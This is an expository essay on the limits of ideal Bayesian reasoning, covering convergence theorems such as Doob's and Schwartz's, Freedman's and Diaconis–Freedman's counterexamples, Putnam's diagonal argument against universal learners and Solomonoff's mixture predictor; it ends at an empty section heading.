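# The limits of ideal Bayesian inference, and of ideal-agent models for real learning systems

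## Ideal Bayesian inference and what complete clarity would require

Bayesian inference is a method of reasoning under uncertainty in which the reasoner holds beliefs by degrees and revises them by a fixed mathematical rule as evidence comes in. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister and mathematician whose essay, published posthumously in 1763, contains the core ideas. Statisticians use it to estimate quantities from data, and many philosophers treat it as a theory of how a rational person should think. The ideal Bayesian reasoner is an imaginary reasoner who follows the method without error.

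Could an ideal Bayesian reasoner end up with no uncertainty about the world, logic or itself? And what do we miss when we apply this model to people and machines, which fall short of the ideal? Both answers depend on what a reasoner must do to count as ideal, which is less than people often assume in some respects and far more in others.

### Degrees of belief and how they change

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). To assign credences, a reasoner starts with a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual. A proposition is the set of possibilities in which it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two norms that most Bayesians add to this framework.

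The first is that credences obey the axioms of probability. No credence is below 0, the full set of possibilities gets credence 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. Someone who is 0.7 confident of rain must therefore be 0.3 confident of no rain. The axioms do not determine whether 0.7 is a sensible credence.

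The second norm, conditionalization, governs change. Suppose the reasoner learns some evidence E and nothing else. Every possibility that E rules out drops to 0, and the reasoner multiplies the credences of the survivors by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. In symbols, where Cr is the old credence function, the new credence in a hypothesis H is

Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E),

which reads "the credence in H given E". The credences before the evidence are the prior, and those after it the posterior. The common factor matters a good deal for what follows. If two possibilities both fit the evidence, and the reasoner thought one of them twice as likely as the other, it still thinks so afterwards.

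Bayes' theorem, or Bayes' rule, rewrites the same quantity in a form that is easier to use:

Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E).

The likelihood, Cr(E | H), measures how strongly the hypothesis predicts the evidence. When a hypothesis gives the evidence a specific chance, the likelihood is normally that chance. Two hypotheses are easiest to compare using odds, because the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose a coin lands heads with chance either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal prior credence in each. If one toss lands heads, the odds in favour of the second hypothesis go from 1:1 to 6:4, so its credence rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

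### Why anyone should reason this way

The oldest defence of the probability axioms is an argument about betting. Assume that a person with credence 0.75 in a proposition will pay up to $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true. If the same person has credence 0.30 in the proposition's negation, they will also pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is false. The two credences sum to 1.05, so the tickets together cost $105. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person whose credences satisfy the axioms is never vulnerable to one. A similar argument, with bets placed before and after the evidence arrives, supports conditionalization.

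The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes two worries about this betting argument. A person who hates gambling may decline a cheap bet on something they are very confident of, so credence is only loosely linked to betting. Losing money also seems to be a practical fault, whereas the argument is supposed to show a fault in the beliefs themselves.

A newer defence scores credences by their accuracy and doesn't involve money. One common score charges a penalty equal to the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, with truth counted as 1 and falsehood as 0. The same incoherent person has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. If the proposition is true, the total penalty is 0.0625 + 0.09 = 0.1525. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1, would incur 0.15125. If the proposition is false, the penalties are 1.0525 and 1.05125, so the coherent pair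 does slightly better either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states the general theorem for every accuracy score that is continuous and "strictly proper", meaning that any coherent set of credences has the best expected score when the expectation is calculated using those credences. Under all such scores, any incoherent credences do worse than some coherent alternative in every possible state of the world, and no alternative does better than coherent credences in every state.

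Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended this approach to conditionalization. If a reasoner knows that it will learn exactly one of a list of mutually exclusive propositions, and must choose in advance how to respond to each, then planning to conditionalize has the highest expected accuracy. When the reasoner evaluates its plan for the case where it learns E, only the possibilities in which E is true count, and their relative weights are the same as in its old credences given E. When expected accuracy is calculated with those conditional credences, the credences that score best are the conditional credences themselves, so the reasoner should plan to adopt them.

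These are good arguments, but they rest on assumptions. Greaves and Wallace's argument holds only if the evidence is a true proposition, learned with certainty, from a list known beforehand. The argument for the axioms holds only if credences do not alter the facts they are about. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a case where that second assumption fails. A mind-reader controls whether X is true. He makes X true for anyone whose credences are exactly 0.8 in X and 0.1 in its negation. For everyone else, he makes X false if their credence in X is above 0.5, and true otherwise. Credences of 0.8 and 0.1 are incoherent because they do not sum to 1, yet they get a penalty of 0.05, while all others get at least 0.25. James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, two of the main defenders of the accuracy approach, accept that it does not support the axioms in such a case.

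Another limit is that the reasoner in Greaves and Wallace's argument calculates expected accuracy with its own prior. A reasoner with a bizarre prior also expects to do best by conditionalizing, and will reach bizarre conclusions by following the rule correctly. So the usual arguments justify a way of holding and changing credences, but they don't guarantee that the credences will end up near the truth.

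### Four requirements

"Complete clarity" is not a standard term in philosophy or statistics. It serves here as shorthand for the state in which an ideal reasoner would have nothing left to be unsure of, and it has four parts:

1. On every question, the reasoner's credence goes to the truth: towards 1 for the true answer and towards 0 for the false ones.
2. The reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it is certain of, and every truth of logic.
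3. The reasoner knows its own credences and how reliable they are.
4. The result does not depend on the prior the reasoner happened to start with.

The closest thing in the literature to complete clarity is the accuracy theorists' omniscient credence function, which assigns 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. They measure how far other credence functions are from it. A coherent reasoner can be very far from it. For example, someone who assigns 0.5 to each side of every coin toss in history is coherent but has learned nothing about how any of them landed. The convergence theorems are about whether evidence closes this gap, and they have strong results but some serious exceptions.

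The second requirement follows from the probability axioms. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so its credence must be 1, however long its shortest proof. This is suspicious because the model assumes that the reasoner has already identified every logical truth and doesn't explain how.

The third requirement, by contrast, does not follow from the axioms. A reasoner can have coherent credences about the weather and no opinions about its own mind. A reasoner that does have such opinions can lose certainty, as a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius shows. A traveller to Shangri-La knows that guardians will toss a fair coin to choose her route. If it lands heads, she goes by the mountains. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, and on arrival the guardians replace her memory of the sea with a false memory of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and as she walks through the mountains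 she is certain that she is there. When she arrives, her accurate memory is left alone. But she would have the same memory either way, so her credence that she came by the mountains falls from 1 to 0.5. Conditionalization cannot produce this change, because it never lowers a credence of 1. The ideal reasoner avoids this problem only because the model assumes that its memory works and that it can trust that memory.

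Bayesians disagree about the fourth requirement. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, including priors that never generalize from experience, however uniform that experience has been. Objective Bayesians want a prior free of bias, and usually start from the idea that one should spread credence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. But the result depends on which quantity the credence is spread over. Suppose a square's side is between 1 and 4 centimetres. If credence is spread evenly over the length, the credence that the side is under 2 centimetres is 1/3. If it is spread evenly over the area, which runs from 1 to 16 square centimetres, the credence in the same proposition (an area under 4) is 3/15, or 1/5. A third method, which Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes developed from the symmetries of physical units, gives 1/2. Defenders of the even spread reply that at least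 one of the judgements of "no reason to do otherwise" must be mistaken. They may be right, but they still need to show which one.

Even if the objective side were right and evidence fixed exactly one rational credence for every proposition, the first requirement would still be unmet, because that credence might well be 0.5.

### Three reasoners

Arguments about what "the ideal Bayesian" can know often go wrong because the phrase covers reasoners with very different powers. It helps to distinguish three. The first has unlimited powers and holds whatever credences the axioms require, and we don't ask how it worked them out. The second is computable, so a program could produce its credences to any required precision, given enough time and memory. The third is practicable, so it has to finish its work with the hardware and time available to a real person or machine.

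The line between the first and the second comes from a theorem about programs. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out mechanically, and it may stop or run for ever. For example, a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if such a number exists, and running it for a billion steps without success does not show that it never will. The halting problem is to write a single program that takes any program and input and correctly determines whether that program halts on that input. Alan Turing's work of 1936 established that no such program can exist. Suppose one did, and call it the checker. We could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program, uses the checker to determine whether that program halts when run on its own text, and does the opposite by looping for ever if the answer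 is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". If we run the contrary program on its own text, whichever answer the checker gives about it is wrong. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if, as here, no single program answers all of them correctly. The term applies to the class because any single question in it has a fixed answer, which a trivial program could print, even if nobody knows whether that program should print "halts" or "runs for ever".

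Whether a given program halts on a given input is a mathematical question, so a reasoner who fully met the second requirement would assign credence 1 or 0 to its halting. A program that could compute those credences even to within a quarter would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So no computable reasoner is completely clear about mathematics. This limit doesn't apply to the reasoner with unlimited powers, because its definition doesn't require it to be a program. To conclude from undecidability that no conceivable reasoner could know everything is to confuse the computable reasoner with the unlimited one.

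The practicable reasoner has further difficulty satisfying the axioms, which require credences to be exact real numbers, potentially with infinitely many digits, and perfectly coherent with one another. No human has ever met these requirements. The computable reasoner can approximate any computable value as closely as desired, although this may take longer than the age of the universe.

### A coin that keeps a secret

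Unlimited computing power would not be enough for complete clarity. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) shows this with a small example. Someone tosses a coin repeatedly and reports only heads or tails. The coin has a two-thirds chance of landing on one side, but the reasoner does not know which side, or whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The reasoner therefore has six hypotheses and gives each a prior credence of 1/6.

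Ten tosses produce seven heads and three tails. If the bias is towards heads, the chance of that exact sequence is (2/3)^7 × (1/3)^3, or 128/59,049. If it is towards tails, the chance is (1/3)^7 × (2/3)^3, or 8/59,049. The first chance is 16 times the second, so even odds become 16 to 1 in favour of the heads bias, and credence in it rises from 0.5 to about 0.94. With seventy heads in a hundred tosses, the odds would be about a trillion to one.

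The denomination is another matter.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After 7 heads in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads bias, nickel | 1/6 | 16/51 |
| Heads bias, dime | 1/6 | 16/51 |
| Heads bias, quarter | 1/6 | 16/51 |
| Tails bias, nickel | 1/6 | 1/51 |
| Tails bias, dime | 1/6 | 1/51 |
| Tails bias, quarter | 1/6 | 1/51 |

The credence that the coin is a nickel is 16/51 + 1/51 = 17/51, or 1/3, which is where it began. It will still be 1/3 after a million tosses. The reasoner has made no mistake, and more computing power would not change the result. A nickel and a dime with the same bias give every sequence of tosses the same probability, so their likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds between them never change. Statisticians call this nonidentifiability.

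An unequal prior does not help. Suppose a second reasoner believes that heads-biased coins are nickels with credence 0.6, and that tails-biased ones are equally likely to be any of the three. This reasoner's credence in "nickel" starts at about 0.47 and rises towards 0.6 as the heads accumulate, but goes no higher. The tosses teach this reasoner only about the bias, and the 0.6 comes from its prior. It will disagree with the first reasoner about the denomination for as long as the tossing goes on, even though both update perfectly on the same evidence. So the example defeats the first and fourth requirements, but not the third, because either reasoner can work out beforehand that the tosses will never settle the denomination. Belot observes that Bayesians facing this sort of problem do admit that they may not succeed.

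Looking at the coin would help a clumsy reasoner as much as an ideal one, because it provides a new kind of evidence, about which the hypotheses make different predictions. If two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the reasoner will ever observe, perfect updating cannot separate them. The reasoner may still prefer one, say because it is simpler, but that preference comes from the prior. Belot himself calls examples like the coin silly and points to more serious ones in the statistical literature, including work on reconstructing evolutionary trees.

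## From 1937: theorems of convergence to the truth and their first exceptions

In 1937 the French mathematician Paul Lévy proved a theorem that is still the main reason for optimism about Bayesian learning. Suppose a reasoner receives an endless stream of observations and conditionalizes on each one. Take any proposition A that the complete stream would settle, even if no finite part of it would. Then, by the reasoner's own prior, the following happens with probability 1:

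Cr(A | first n observations) → 1 if A is true, and → 0 if A is false, as n grows.

For example, A might be the proposition that the long-run frequency of heads in a series of coin tosses is above one half. A million tosses cannot settle this, because later tosses could have a different frequency of heads, but the whole infinite record does. No record of tosses settles whether the coin is a nickel or a dime, so Lévy's theorem does not guarantee convergence to the truth on that question.

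### Why credences settle down

A Bayesian reasoner can't foresee which way its own credence will move. The earlier coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the reasoner starts with credence 0.5 in each. Heads on the first toss would raise its credence that the chance is 0.6 from 0.5 to 0.6, and tails would lower it to 0.4. The reasoner thinks heads and tails equally likely on that toss, so its expected credence afterward is still 0.5. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

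The American mathematician Joseph Doob found a way to show that such a sequence can't swing back and forth for ever. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if A is true and always sells at the reasoner's current credence in A. A trader buys whenever the price is $0.40 or less and sells once it reaches $0.60 or more. Each round trip earns at least $0.20, and the most the trader can lose is the $0.40 paid for a ticket still in hand. But the reasoner regards every price as fair, so it calculates the trader's expected profit as zero. The expected number of round trips is therefore at most two. Endless swings between 0.4 and 0.6 would mean infinitely many round trips, so the reasoner must give them probability 0. The same argument applies to any other pair of prices, so the reasoner must give probability 1 to its credence settling on some limit.

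The limit is 1 or 0 because a finite part of the record can settle whether an event arbitrarily close to A occurred. Once that part has arrived, an intermediate credence in A becomes very improbable.

Lévy's theorem is about propositions that the data settle, whereas a scientist usually wants to know about a hypothesis behind the data, such as a coin's chance of heads. Doob's consistency theorem of 1949 extends the convergence result to such hypotheses. Doob barely outlined the proof, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives it in full. The theorem assumes that the reasoner has a prior over the values of an unknown quantity θ, that the observations are independent and identically distributed given θ, and that different values of θ give different distributions. Then, for every true value in some set with prior probability 1, the posterior almost surely concentrates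 around that value, meaning that the credence that θ lies within any given interval around it, however narrow, tends to 1.

By the law of large numbers, the frequencies of each kind of observation in an infinite record reveal the distribution, which determines θ because no two values of θ share a distribution. The complete data therefore determine θ, and the martingale argument applies. Researchers still use the theorem in this form. For instance, *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) relies on it for a model in which a hidden quantity generates independent observations.

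### Two people who start out disagreeing

These results also offered an answer to the complaint that Bayesian priors are merely personal. If evidence leads everyone to the truth, people who start with different priors will come to agree. The American statistician Leonard Savage used convergence in this way in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

Suppose two people watch tosses of the coin with the two-thirds bias. One starts with a credence of 0.01 that it favours heads, and the other with 0.99. Each head doubles their odds that it favours heads, and each tail halves them. After 20 heads and 10 tails, both have multiplied their odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and their credences are about 0.91 and 0.99999. After 40 heads and 20 tails, their credences differ by about 0.0001.

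In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result, which does not need independent observations or a hidden quantity behind them. It concerns two people's probabilities for the whole stream, P and Q. QuantEcon's teaching text *Merging of Opinions* gives the condition in its one-sided form: any event with probability 0 under P must also have probability 0 under Q. If it holds, then with probability 1 under Q, the largest difference between the two people's probabilities for any event in the entire future shrinks to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both people are certain that they will come to agree.

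This condition is strong because "any event" includes events about the infinite long run. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is exactly fair, and Bob spreads his credence evenly over all chances of heads from 0 to 1. Both give positive probability to every finite sequence of tosses. But Ann gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency of exactly one half, while Bob gives it 0, and no number of tosses changes either probability. Their forecasts for the next toss still converge if the coin is fair.

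Now suppose Bob puts 1% of his credence on exact fairness and spreads the rest evenly. Ann's probabilities then satisfy the condition relative to Bob's, and she is certain that the two of them will merge. Bob isn't certain, because he thinks it 99% likely that the coin is unfair and that Ann will never notice. Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth, since two people who share a mistaken prior agree from the start.

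### Who is certain, and of what

An event with probability 0 can still happen. Each infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability 0, and one of them occurs. Belot points out that a fair coin could land heads a third of the time forever, and any sensible reasoner who watched it would become convinced that its chance of heads was one third. Such bad luck has probability 0 according to the true chances, so it is not much of an objection to Bayesian reasoning.

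The exceptions in Doob's theorem are more serious. They include a set of possible truths to which the reasoner's own prior gives probability 0, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this set is small by anyone else's standard. Someone who starts out certain that θ has one particular value satisfies the theorem, but will be wrong for ever if θ has any other value. Miller thinks this criticism misses the point, because nobody has to choose such a prior. If θ consists of finitely many numbers and the prior is spread smoothly over all their possible values, convergence can fail only on a set of zero volume. He concedes that one still can't say, for any given value, whether convergence will happen.

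Lorraine Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, gives an example where the exception is a single point. A device produces random numbers spread evenly between 0 and an upper limit. The limit is 2/θ if the device's setting θ is strictly between 1 and 2, and 1 if θ is exactly 1. A reasoner spreads credence evenly over the settings, and the true setting is 1, so every number falls below 1. Such numbers are evidence for settings near 2, where the limit is barely above 1. The reasoner's average estimate of the setting is 1.5 at the start, about 1.83 after ten numbers and 1.98 after a hundred, and it approaches 2, which is as far from the truth as it could get. Yet its forecasts of the next number become nearly perfect. If the prior instead puts half its weight on exactly 1, the credence in the true setting is about 0.85 after ten numbers and 0.98 after a hundred.

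The theorems also give no general bound on how long convergence takes. With the two-thirds coin, someone whose prior credence in the true bias is one in a million needs about 20 more heads than tails to reach even odds, which takes about 60 tosses. Someone who starts at one in 10^30 needs a surplus of about 100, which takes about 300 tosses. For any number of tosses, some prior will require more. A bound is possible if we exclude very extreme priors. Diaconis and Freedman (1990), in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, consider priors over the chances of a die that all give at least some minimum weight to every region of reasonable size. For every possible sequence of throws, the posteriors gather around the observed proportions at a rate that we can bound in advance. But an unlucky run can still put the observed proportions far from the true chances.

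### A prior that leaves nothing out and still fails

In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), the American statistician David Freedman showed that for a coin, a die or any other process with finitely many outcomes, convergence fails only if the prior gives zero probability to some region around the truth. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, convergence can also fail for other priors.

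His result uses the support of a prior, which is the set of hypotheses whose every neighbourhood, however small, gets positive credence. For example, a uniform prior over the chance of heads gives credence 0 to exactly 0.5, but positive credence to every range around 0.5, however narrow, so 0.5 is in the support. With finitely many outcomes, the posterior converges to the true hypothesis if and only if that hypothesis is in the support.

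With infinitely many possible outcomes, the posterior can fail to converge to the true hypothesis even when that hypothesis is in the prior's support. Suppose each observation is the number of tries it takes to get a success, and each try succeeds with chance 1/4. Freedman constructed a prior that has the true hypothesis in its support but whose posterior converges, with probability 1 under the true chances, to the hypothesis that the chance of success is 3/4.

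A simplified prior shows how this can happen. For each whole number N from 1 up, hypothesis HN allows only the results 1 to N and keeps their true proportions to one another. When N is large, HN is very close to the truth, because it rules out only rare large results. The prior gives H1 a credence of 1/4, H2 1/16, H3 1/256, and so on, each the square of the one before. The remaining credence, roughly 0.68, goes to the wrong hypothesis W, on which the chance of success is 3/4. Every neighbourhood of the truth contains some HN, so the truth is in the support.

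Now suppose that after 100 observations the largest result is 16. This refutes H1 to H15. The remaining hypotheses HN predict the data far better than W, typically by a factor of about 9 per observation, or about 2^317 over all 100. But their combined prior credence is only about 2^-65,536, so W's posterior credence is still far higher than theirs. More data only move credence further from the truth, because larger results keep refuting the best remaining HN, and the next one's prior credence is too small for its better predictions to make up the difference.

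Freedman attributes the failure to the "tails", the rare large outcomes. At any moment the reasoner has seen only finitely many outcomes but must hold opinions about all of them, and a prior with a strong prejudice about the unseen ones can keep the reasoner from converging to the truth. The value 3/4 is not special. If the true distribution has infinitely many possible outcomes, then for any wrong distribution there is a prior that has the truth in its support but leads the reasoner to that wrong distribution.

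In 1965 Freedman showed that such failures are in one sense typical. Among all pairs of a true hypothesis and a prior, those where the posterior converges to the truth form a "meagre" set, the topological counterpart of a negligible set. This is compatible with Doob's theorem, because each prior gives probability 0 to the set of truths on which it fails, however large that set is topologically. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, reports that results like Freedman's persuaded many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for problems with infinitely many dimensions, at least by the standard of finding the truth whatever it is. Kleijn thinks they should have concluded only that a condition was missing, and notes that Schwartz had already found one.

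### Priors that work

Schwartz measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth using what statisticians now call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an observation's probability under the truth to its probability under the hypothesis, averaged over the observations that the truth produces. A divergence of 0.01 means that each observation lowers the hypothesis's probability relative to the truth's by about 1% on average.

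Her condition requires the prior to give positive weight to the hypotheses within any given divergence of the truth, however small. It also requires the data to permit a test that separates the truth from all the hypotheses outside a given neighbourhood, with error rates that fall to zero uniformly. If both requirements hold, the posterior credence in that neighbourhood tends to 1 with probability 1 under the true distribution.

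The proof compares two exponential rates. Suppose the test ensures that the far hypotheses together lose at least 5% of their weight relative to the truth with each observation, while the hypotheses within a divergence of 0.01 lose only about 1%. The odds against the far hypotheses then grow by about 4% per observation, or by a factor of about e^40 after a thousand observations. The near hypotheses can start with any weight greater than zero.

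In the simplified version of Freedman's example, every HN gives probability 0 to results that do occur, so its divergence from the truth is infinite, although it looks close by the ordinary standard. Only W is at a finite divergence. In the example of the device that produces random numbers, the prior does put plenty of weight at a small divergence, but convergence fails because no test can reliably tell a limit of 1 from limits arbitrarily close to 1.

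Schwartz's theorem improves on Doob's because it applies to a specified truth, whereas Doob's leaves out a set of possible truths to which the prior gives probability 0. It still requires the prior to give positive probability to distributions arbitrarily close to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the reasoner can't check directly. This condition is also stricter than necessary. Kleijn describes data that fall in an interval of known width but unknown location. Even a slight shift of the interval gives probability 0 to some values that can occur, so the divergence is infinite and no prior meets Schwartz's condition, but the posterior still converges to the truth.

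Freedman's 1963 paper had offered another remedy, a family of "tail-free" priors that work for every distribution over the positive integers. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) explains these priors by breaking a stick of length 1 into pieces. The first piece is a random fraction of the stick, and its length is the probability of the result 1. The second is a random fraction of what remains, and its length is the probability of the result 2, and so on. The fractions are independent, can fall in any interval between 0 and 1, and are large enough on average to use up the stick.

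Independence prevents a prior bias about the tail from outweighing the evidence. The kth fraction is the chance that a result equals k, given that it is at least k, so it can be learned as easily as the bias of a coin. When the chance of success is 1/4, every fraction is 1/4. Suppose each fraction has a uniform prior. If 25 of the first 100 results are 1, the estimate of the first fraction is 26/102, or about 0.25. If 19 of the other 75 are 2, the estimate of the second is 20/77, or about 0.26. This reasoner will converge to the truth, unlike one who uses Freedman's other prior. A statistician with firm opinions about the first few probabilities can also keep them and use stick-breaking only for the rest.

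### A reasonable prior that fails

The obvious Bayesian reply to Freedman's bad prior was that nobody would ever use it. So Diaconis and Freedman looked for failures among priors that statisticians had proposed. They found one in the ordinary problem of estimating a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors have an unknown distribution symmetric around zero.

The prior for the quantity is a standard bell curve. The prior for the errors comes from the Dirichlet family, which is tail-free and works well for distributions over the integers. A Dirichlet prior needs a central guess, which here is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. The true errors have a smooth distribution with three humps, the tallest at zero. If the quantity is really 0, then after many measurements the Bayesian estimate is close to some positive number about half the time and close to its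 negative the other half. More measurements don't fix this, although the plain average of the same measurements would converge to 0.

This happens because, for some error distributions, the estimate is close to the one we would get by assuming that the errors follow the Cauchy curve. Under that assumption, each measurement x multiplies the weight of a candidate value θ by 1/(1 + (x − θ)²). Diaconis and Freedman illustrate the problem with errors that take only two values, say +2 and −2. A pair with one of each multiplies the weight of the true value, 0, by 1/25, but multiplies the weights of about 1.73 and −1.73 by 1/16. After 50 such pairs, the two wrong values each have about 5 billion times the weight of the true one. A single extra +2 then gives 1.73 about 14 times the weight of −1.73, so small imbalances in the data move the estimate from one side to the other.

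Critics objected that the prior effectively excluded the true error distribution, because a Dirichlet prior gives probability one to distributions concentrated on separate points, and the true one is smooth. Diaconis and Freedman answer that the true distribution is still in the prior's support, and that after any failure one can find some feature that distinguishes the truth from what is typical under the prior. Andrew Barron, in a published discussion of their work, blames the Dirichlet prior, which he calls a poor choice. Schwartz's condition partly supports him, because a smooth distribution is at infinite divergence from any distribution concentrated on separate points. But competent people had recommended this prior, and its fault was hard to see without the mathematics.

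The failure also matters to Bayesians who reject the idea of a true distribution. Diaconis and Freedman prove that, under mild conditions, a prior converges to the truth everywhere if and only if every other Bayesian is sure of coming to agree with its owner about future observations. So if a prior fails somewhere, some other Bayesian is not sure of coming to agree with its owner. This kind of agreement is weaker than Blackwell and Dubins's, so the result also covers people who assign zero probability to some of what the other thinks possible.

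They write that someone who really holds a sharply defined prior should still use it, and that failure on a set with prior probability 0 is then irrelevant. But most statisticians have only a rough opinion and fill in the details for mathematical convenience. In simple problems the data soon overwhelm those details, but in problems with many dimensions "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have."

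They advise inventing some data, computing the posterior, and changing the prior if the posterior doesn't look sensible. This is good advice for a statistician, but conditionalization contains no such step. An ideal reasoner with Freedman's prior is certain that it will find the truth, and conditionalization would not lead it to choose another prior.

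## From 1963: why no computable learner can find every computable pattern

A Bayesian reasoner converges to the truth only if its prior suits the problem, so a single prior that suited every problem would be useful. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no machine could use such a prior. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who had been developing an "inductive logic", a formal system for calculating how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis.

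Putnam considered a simple kind of learning. Objects arrive in a fixed order, and each one either has some property, such as being red, or lacks it. We can write 1 for a red object and 0 for any other, so the data are a sequence of bits. After each bit, the learner gives a probability that the next one will be 1. Putnam made two demands of an ideal method for this task:

1. If some program could print the whole sequence, the method's probability for the correct next bit eventually rises above 1/2 and stays there.
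2. The method is itself computable.

No method can both find every computable pattern and be computable itself, though each demand is reasonable. The first is reasonable because Carnap wanted to reconstruct how scientists reason, and Putnam thought scientists would eventually notice any computable pattern. The second is reasonable because nobody can follow an uncomputable method, even with unlimited time and paper.

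### The diagonal argument

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018). Given any computable learner, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by running the learner on the bits so far and adding whichever bit it gives the lower probability, or either one if there is a tie. Because the learner is computable, a program can do this, so the sequence is a computable pattern. But the learner never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it fails the first demand.

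Turing's proof about the halting problem uses the same trick.

Laplace's rule of succession, for example, sets the probability that the next bit is 1 at (ones + 1)/(trials + 2). Conditionalization gives the same value if the reasoner treats the bits as tosses of a coin and spreads its prior evenly over the chance of a 1. If we choose 1 to break ties, the construction goes as follows.

| Bits so far | Rule's probability of a 1 | Bit we add | Probability the rule gave that bit |
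|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. A child would soon see the pattern, but Laplace's rule, which counts the ones and ignores their order, can never detect it.

We could repair the rule by giving half of the prior credence to the hypothesis that the bits alternate, starting with 1. The repaired learner masters 1, 0, 1, 0. But it gives the first bit a 3/4 probability of being 1, so the construction starts with a 0. That 0 refutes the alternation hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule, and the sequence continues 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The repaired learner never masters this sequence. Any further computable repair also leaves some pattern the learner misses.

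Sterkenburg recounts two answers from Carnap. The first was that his published methods did not assume that objects come in any order, so the difficulty did not apply to them. The second was that a future system for ordered objects would need to learn only "laws of finite span", on which each bit depends on a fixed number of bits just before it. Carnap replied that no physicist would take seriously a law like the one in Putnam's example, a sequence with red objects at exactly the prime-numbered positions.

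Restricting the patterns in this way avoids the contradiction. A computable learner can learn every law of finite span, and the diagonal construction then produces a pattern of some other kind. But a good method should presumably be able to learn Putnam's prime-number law too. Someone watching a lamp that lit up at seconds 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 would probably work out the pattern.

Putnam blamed Carnap's kind of rule and thought another method could do better. On the hypothetico-deductive method, scientists propose hypotheses over time and always accept the earliest one that fits all the data so far. This method will find any computable pattern that somebody eventually proposes. Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour objected in 1994 that its success depends on the stream of proposals. No program can list all the computable patterns and nothing else, so a stream that contains them all is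 itself uncomputable. If Putnam's method may use an uncomputable source, Carnap's methods should be allowed to use one too. Sterkenburg adds that a Bayesian with a list of hypotheses, like Putnam's scientists, will find the truth if it is on the list. Putnam's theorem therefore limits all computable methods and gives no reason to prefer non-Bayesian ones.

### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, working independently of Putnam, proposed a learner that was supposed to be at least as good as any other. It would combine the predictions of all programs in a weighted average.

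Suppose we have a list of predictors. Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that predictor i gives to a whole sequence x, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to each bit in turn. Give each predictor a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. The mixture gives x the probability

m(x) = w(1)p₁(x) + w(2)p₂(x) + w(3)p₃(x) + …

and predicts the next bit by conditionalization. This is an ordinary Bayesian reasoner whose prior is the list of weights.

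We can measure how well it does with the logarithmic loss. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that occurred loses −log₂ q, so it loses nothing if it was certain and right, 1 bit if it said 1/2, and 2 bits if it said 1/4. Adding up the losses over a sequence is the same as taking the logarithm of the product, so the total loss on x is −log₂ p(x). None of the terms in the mixture's sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

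m(x) ≥ w(i)pᵢ(x).

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

−log₂ m(x) ≤ −log₂ pᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i).

The mixture's loss therefore exceeds predictor i's by at most −log₂ w(i) bits, for any sequence of any length. If w(i) is 1/1024, or 2⁻¹⁰, the excess is at most 10 bits.

On the alternating sequence, Laplace's rule loses about 11 bits over the first ten predictions and 103 over the first hundred, and its losses grow without limit. A mixture that gives the alternation hypothesis a weight of 1/1024 loses at most 10 bits over the whole infinite sequence. It loses at least 1 bit every time it gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can assign a probability that low at most ten times.

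The bound holds on every sequence, whereas the convergence theorems of Lévy and Doob hold only with probability 1. If the data come from a chance process on the list, such as a biased coin, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem also applies, so the mixture's predictions converge to the true chances with probability 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, cite a result on the number of errors. By this result, if someone who knows the true chances would make E errors, the mixture is expected to make only about the square root of E more, up to a constant factor.

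### Programs that never answer

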